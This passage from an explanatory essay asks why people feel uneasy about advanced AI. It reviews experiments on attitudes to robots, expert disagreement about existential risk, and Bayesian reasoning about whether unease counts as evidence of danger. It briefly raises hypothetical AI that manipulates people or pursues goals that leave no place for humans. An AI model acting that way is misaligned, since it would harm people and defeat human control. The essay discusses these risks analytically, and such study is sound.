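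With about 23 people in each of its four groups, the study could reliably detect only large differences between any two groups, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations, which is less than half the average height difference between men and women. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, so the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. Since 2017, people have become used to sympathetic talk from computers. If the effect has faded, it was probably a response to novelty more than to danger.

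Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) found that participants who had just read about advances in AI rated traits that machines seem to lack, such as personality or a sense of morality, as more essential to being human than participants who had read about something else did. This fits Vinge's suggestion that superhuman machines disturb our notions of being, but it also suggests that people respond by revising their idea of what a human is rather than losing it.

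In 2019, Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni asked people whether they would rather see workers replaced by robots or by other people. About 60 percent preferred other people when somebody else was losing the job, but fewer than 40 percent did when they imagined losing their own. The researchers think this is because losing to another person invites a painful comparison, whereas few people measure their worth against a machine. People may therefore dislike the idea of machines displacing humanity, yet find it less humiliating than being displaced by a colleague.

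Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested a common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI does now. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more to begin with. The complaint therefore seems mistaken, at least about the immediate effect of headlines on individuals. Talk of extinction might still distract politicians and funders, who have limited time and money. The experiments also show how easily headlines can raise worry about extinction without telling people anything new about the risk, so a poll taken after a month of frightening headlines partly reflects the news coverage.

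### What divides the worried from the unworried

*Why They Disagree* suggests that worried and unworried experts mostly want the same things, which would be surprising if unease were mostly a matter of temperament or values. Its three researchers used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. They then paired each pessimistic conclusion with each optimistic one and looked for where the reasoning first diverged.

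| Kind of claim | Share of the basic disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers made such claims |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on how hard it would be to keep AI safe. LeCun expects capabilities to grow gradually, with countermeasures keeping pace. If an AI tried to manipulate you, he says, your own AI assistant would block it as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks that keeping a superintelligence permanently safe would be like writing the most complex program ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. A spam filter can be corrected after it misses a message, but he thinks people would get no second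 chance if they failed to keep a superintelligence safe.

The researchers find that people in the debate divide mainly over whether AI is something its makers design or something whose behaviour emerges in ways they can't foresee. Pessimists most often describe machines whose goals leave no place for people. The optimists' most common reply, from ten speakers, is that there is no credible path to superintelligence any time soon, and some add that designed machines would lack the drives that evolution gave to animals. The two sides are disputing two claims in the case for alarm, that machines will surpass people and that the machines' aims would harm people, and they hardly discuss the value of human control.

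The guests on one podcast are not a representative sample, and an interviewer who admires his guests may not press them on their values. Speakers also left more than 40 percent of their value judgements unstated, so the language models had to infer them. But the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar result by a different method. In 2023 it brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, and had them study each other's arguments for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent.

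The arguments barely moved either group. Yet when the institute asked about a broader range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the probability at 30 percent and the worried group put it at 40. The sceptics expected things to go slowly but weren't confident that they would go well, which brings their view close to Vinge's wish that the Singularity were a thousand years away.

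### Danger, pride and films

The simplest explanation of the unease is that people sense a real danger. It makes sense to be wary of a powerful stranger with unknown aims, and natural selection would probably have favoured such wariness. This explanation fits the warnings that followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which Hinton compares to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. But a wariness that developed among people and predators responds to faces, voices and sudden movements. It may therefore react too strongly to a companion robot and hardly at all to faceless software that gradually takes over a country's payments. Ferrari and colleagues' findings on androids also suggest this. If the instinct is responding to the wrong features, it might still be right about superintelligence, but only by luck.

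A less flattering explanation for the unease is that people are defending their own importance. Turing wrote in 1950 that we like to believe humans are in some subtle way superior to the rest of creation. He thought intellectuals might feel this most strongly because they value thinking more than others do. Hinton made the same point when he told Big Technology that people want to think they are special.

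Turing and Hinton, however, were explaining why people *deny* that machines can think. Pride in being human could make someone feel threatened by clever machines, but it could also lead them to decide that the machines aren't really clever and stop worrying. Pride also explains Hinton's own alarm very poorly, since he readily calls today's chatbots conscious and still fears what their successors will do. The paperclip maker in Bostrom's argument is frightening even though it has hardly any human traits to envy.

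Fiction might also be the source. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, introduced the word "robot" and ended with almost everyone killed by robots. If films and plays produced the fear, people who had seen more of them should be more afraid. But S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues found in 2016 that older adults who could recall more robots from films were less anxious about robots. Japan is another test, because its comics are full of friendly robots. In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues compared attitudes in several countries and found that the Japanese participants were not especially positive about robots, while the Americans were the least negative. Neither study proves much, since people who dislike robots may avoid films about them, but the findings make it hard to believe that fiction is the main cause.

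Fiction probably influences which dangers people imagine. A story needs opponents and a crisis, so there are many films about robot armies and few about a population that slowly becomes unnecessary. Vinge, however, was a novelist who became uneasy because he couldn't write the story, and he described other science-fiction writers as running into "an opaque wall across the future".

### When the cause of a belief counts against it

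In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells that describes atomic bombs. The next year Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and he tried to keep it secret because, he later said, he knew from Wells what it would mean. His fear was correct, even though it came partly from a novel. Rejecting a belief merely because of its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

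But where a belief came from can matter when the belief itself is being offered as evidence. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is poor evidence of a fire, though the house may still be burning. What matters is how much more likely the alarm is to sound when there is a fire than when there isn't. The same holds for unease:

odds of danger afterwards = odds beforehand × P(unease if there is danger) / P(unease if there is none)

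Suppose you would otherwise put the chance that a new technology is dangerous at 10 percent. If people would feel uneasy about 90 percent of dangerous technologies and 30 percent of harmless ones, their unease should raise your estimate to 25 percent. If they would instead feel uneasy about 60 percent of harmless ones, it should raise your estimate only to about 14 percent. If they would be equally likely to feel uneasy either way, it shouldn't change your estimate.

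Nobody has good figures for how often unease about a technology proves justified, but there have been plenty of false alarms. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA experiments for fear of what might escape from the laboratory, and such experiments are now routine. People have also often been calm about real dangers, and lived comfortably with asbestos and leaded petrol for decades. The general feeling about a technology is therefore weak evidence of either danger or safety.

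A large number of worried people is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them may be relying on the same arguments. About 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a letter in October 2026 calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack. Their agreement would be strong evidence if each had reached that view from separate observations, but it would add little to the arguments themselves if most had read the same few.

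Someone who discovers that their fear has a bad source should return to the estimate of the risk they would have made without the fear, not to zero. If Coxon's terror came entirely from films about aliens, the arguments about power-seeking would be just as strong.

Claims about AI can be true even if the people making them have suspect motives. Hinton says that Huang wants to sell more chips. Huang told CBS News that unsafe products would reduce Nvidia's value, and he has suggested that some of those giving warnings want attention or have political goals. The investor Michael Burry thinks the AI companies are either covering up a slowdown or raising their valuations before they sell shares to the public. These suspicions are good reasons to give little weight to unsupported claims, and Huang's "0%" and Hinton's "gut feeling" are both close to unsupported. Hinton's motives give his claim somewhat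 more weight, since he left a job at Google in 2023 to speak freely.

A gut feeling can also be a form of expertise. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded that people can trust it when their field is regular enough to learn and they have often found out whether they were right. An experienced firefighter who senses that a floor is about to collapse meets these conditions, and a stock picker mostly doesn't. Hinton has had about fifty years of feedback on what neural networks can learn, so his feeling that machines will surpass people deserves some weight. But no one has had any feedback on how machines far cleverer than people would treat them.
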